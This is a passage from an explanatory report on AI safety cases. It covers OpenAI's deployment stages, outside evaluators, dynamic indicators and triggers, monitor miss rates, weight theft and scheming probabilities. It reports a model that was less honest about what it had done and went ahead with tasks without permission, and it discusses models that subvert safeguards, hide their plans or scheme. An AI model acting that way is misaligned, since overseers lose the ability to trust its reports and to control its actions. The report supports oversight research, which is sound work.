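| Use by staff | The internet, workplace chat, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring | The model does not misuse access it is supposed to have, or someone stops it in time |
| Public release | The computers and accounts of customers | Alignment and system-level controls | The safeguards still work for users and tasks that nobody tested |

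The details about staff use come from a summary by IT Home, a Chinese technology site. According to that summary, the main concerns at this stage are models that get around security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised places. The last column applies this report's premises to OpenAI's stages.

When the model has the most access, the safety case relies most on the model's good behavior, which is the hardest layer to check. Once the model has legitimate access to email and code, no firewall can separate proper uses from harmful ones, so the developer needs evidence that the model will behave well. Much of that evidence comes from sandbox testing, where the model had fewer opportunities to do harm.

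OpenAI stopped a model at one of these stages in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. The decision shows that poor alignment results can prevent a release, but it does not show how many problems the tests would miss.

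Tests before deployment can miss failures. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that staff using a model trained for long tasks had seen failures that its tests had not revealed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

Someone other than the developer should also check the evidence. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, "may" review these decisions, which leaves open whether it has to. On 16 November, the company announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would give four outside organisations access to its models and research. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, listed by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

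- Training did not reward the model for subverting its safeguards.
- Demanding tests and red teams do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Its reasoning would be detectable if it did.

These four claims are less independent than they look. If training taught a model to hide its plans, tests and internal use might both show no problems. The absence of observed attempts is strong evidence only if the last claim is true, so a reviewer should not multiply the claims' probabilities as if they were independent.

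Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access is narrower than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

### Changes that undo the claim

A safety case that was entirely true when the developer signed it can later become false. Each change in the table undermines the persistence premise by making one of the other two premises false.

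| Change | What may happen | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fine-tunes the model | The model regains removed knowledge or stops refusing | Effectiveness |
| A customer connects a search tool or database | The model retrieves what its training left out | Necessity |
| Engineers write better scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools | The model succeeds at tasks it failed in tests | Effectiveness |
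| The developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them | Others run the model without the sandbox, filters or monitors | Effectiveness |
| Customers use the model for something new | A hazard arises that the analysts never considered | Necessity |

Theft of the weights is also a common-cause failure, because it removes every restriction and monitor outside the model at once. The only safeguard left is the developer's removal of capabilities from the model itself, and the thief can work on restoring those capabilities in private. Buhl and colleagues point out that deployment can mean anything from access through a company's servers to publication of the weights. A safety case written for server access therefore gives little support for publishing the weights.

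Some changes happen outside the company and will not appear in a record of software changes. For example, a laboratory may publish the data that a filter excluded, computing may become cheaper, or someone may post a jailbreak.

Changes that each seem safe enough at the time can add up to a large risk. Suppose a company makes five changes a month, and each has an independent 2% chance of breaking a premise of the safety case. After a year, the chance that at least one has broken a premise is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, so an annual review would probably come too late.

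### Tying claims to measurements

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers keep measuring the system during use and update the argument with the results. Each important claim has an indicator, which someone measures regularly, and a trigger, the indicator value that requires a review or a shutdown.

| Claim | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
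|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no search tool | Daily list of connected tools | Any new tool | Disconnect it until analysts have redrawn the fault tree |
| Restoring the knowledge costs over $10,000 | Monthly attempt to restore it, at current prices | Cost below $30,000 | Review the case before the next release |
| The monitor misses at most 1 harmful answer in 100 | 200 planted harmful answers a week | Six misses | Block answers about virology until engineers find the cause |

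The margin in the second row gives the developer time to act before the claim becomes false. The third trigger has to allow for chance, because a monitor that meets its target will still miss two planted answers a week on average. It will miss six or more in less than 2% of weeks. But a monitor whose miss rate has tripled will miss six or more in only about 55% of weeks, so the problem might go unnoticed for a week or two. A lower trigger would catch it sooner but cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

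Companies already use some triggers of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment once a model reaches High capability. A model that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The capability limits OpenAI has proposed for the whole industry would also act as triggers. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the company would base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

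Perplexity is easy to measure repeatedly, but it would miss some of the changes that matter. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Better scaffolding could also make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. Indicators like perplexity therefore need to be combined with direct tests of the dangerous abilities.

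A safety case should also state what evidence would allow a stopped system to restart. If the developer sets that standard during a costly pause, it will be under pressure to accept whatever evidence is available.

### Have AI safety cases drifted from engineering practice?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York, argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system leaves service, whereas AI researchers have mostly tried to justify deploying a finished model. The York group objects that this approach counts a model as safe because its developer could not find a problem. Aircraft safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout development as well as on test flights without crashes.

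Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then record the remaining risk and who accepted it. For an AI model, the York group would include decisions about training data and designs that make the model's reasoning harder to read. They worry that a safety case written at the end becomes "paper safety", a document for approving a decision the company has already made.

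Some of their criticisms concern details. One published AI safety case gives evidence for a claim about novel cyberattacks but leaves out the argument that should connect the two. Clymer and colleagues advise reviewing an opposing "risk case", but its inventors meant the risk case to replace the safety case, and the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Opposing arguments may still be useful for AI, but their supporters cannot cite established practice.

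The York group also thinks that a company's culture may matter more as systems become more powerful and harder to understand, and rejects the suggestion that arguments about culture matter only for less capable systems. Robinson's account of OpenAI supports this view, although it comes from one former employee.

Their central criticism is strong, and OpenAI has partly addressed it. The company now wants structured documentation before a training run continues, and it reviews models at several stages. But a record of careful decisions cannot replace tests of the finished model, because a developer's choices do not fully determine what the model learns.

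The York group's example shows how hard it can be to combine measures. They suppose that developers cannot remove all knowledge of weapons from the training data. The developers then use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add *deliberative alignment*, which teaches it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Both measures affect whether the model helps, but leave the knowledge in place. Someone with the weights might undo both measures with one round of fine-tuning, so the second may reduce the remaining risk much less than it appears to.

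They also acknowledge that ordinary risk assessment is hard to apply to extinction, since even a tiny chance of an unlimited harm seems unacceptable. They turn to a British principle that requires the owner of a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. This works for a factory, but if the harm is unlimited, no cost is disproportionate, so someone still has to choose a limit.

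### Whether companies will produce high-assurance cases

Some safety researchers doubt that AI companies will write high-assurance safety cases for very powerful systems. Such a case would have to show, in a form that others can audit, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. To do this, the company would need to protect its model's weights against the most capable governments, which is very difficult, and deal with the possibility that the model is scheming.

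The more likely a model is to be scheming, the more reliable the safeguards must be. Suppose favourable tests bring the estimated chance of scheming down to 3%, and a scheming model would certainly cause a catastrophe unless stopped. To keep the total risk below 0.25%, the safeguards must stop more than 11 out of 12 scheming models. If the tests leave the chance at 20%, the safeguards must fail to stop fewer than 1 in 80. The company needs evidence for these figures without a collection of real scheming models to test.

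The sceptics also doubt that a company would wait until it had such evidence. A pause might last years, and competitors would overtake the company. The most careful company might conclude that it can do more good by staying ahead and using its models for safety research than by pausing alone.

OpenAI treats a full safety case as "an aspirational north star" and is working to improve its documentation in the meantime. Even an incomplete case can reveal a missing route or an untested assumption. But an aspiration doesn't define when the evidence is too weak to continue. The guidelines partly fill this gap by requiring approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can refuse. All three work for the company, though, and may feel the same pressure to continue.

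Common standards would address the competitive problem more directly. A News reports that OpenAI cites the cost of its September pause as a reason for such standards, which would let companies take precautions without falling behind. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Recent events weaken the claim that companies will never accept delays for safety. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and gave up a release, though these delays lasted weeks, whereas the sceptics have years in mind. Anthropic also postponed pre-training new advanced models by six weeks, although InfoCom reports that it did so independently of any security incident.

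Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects instead that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort people's judgement, and thinks that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good criticism of a document written to justify a decision, but that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. Which description fits a particular safety case depends on whether its tests could also lead the company to stop.

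A company could also aim for a looser limit, such as a 5% risk of catastrophe. In the example with a 3% chance of scheming, it would meet that limit for scheming without adding any safeguards. The safety case would be much easier to write, but few people would describe its claim as the absence of a hazard.
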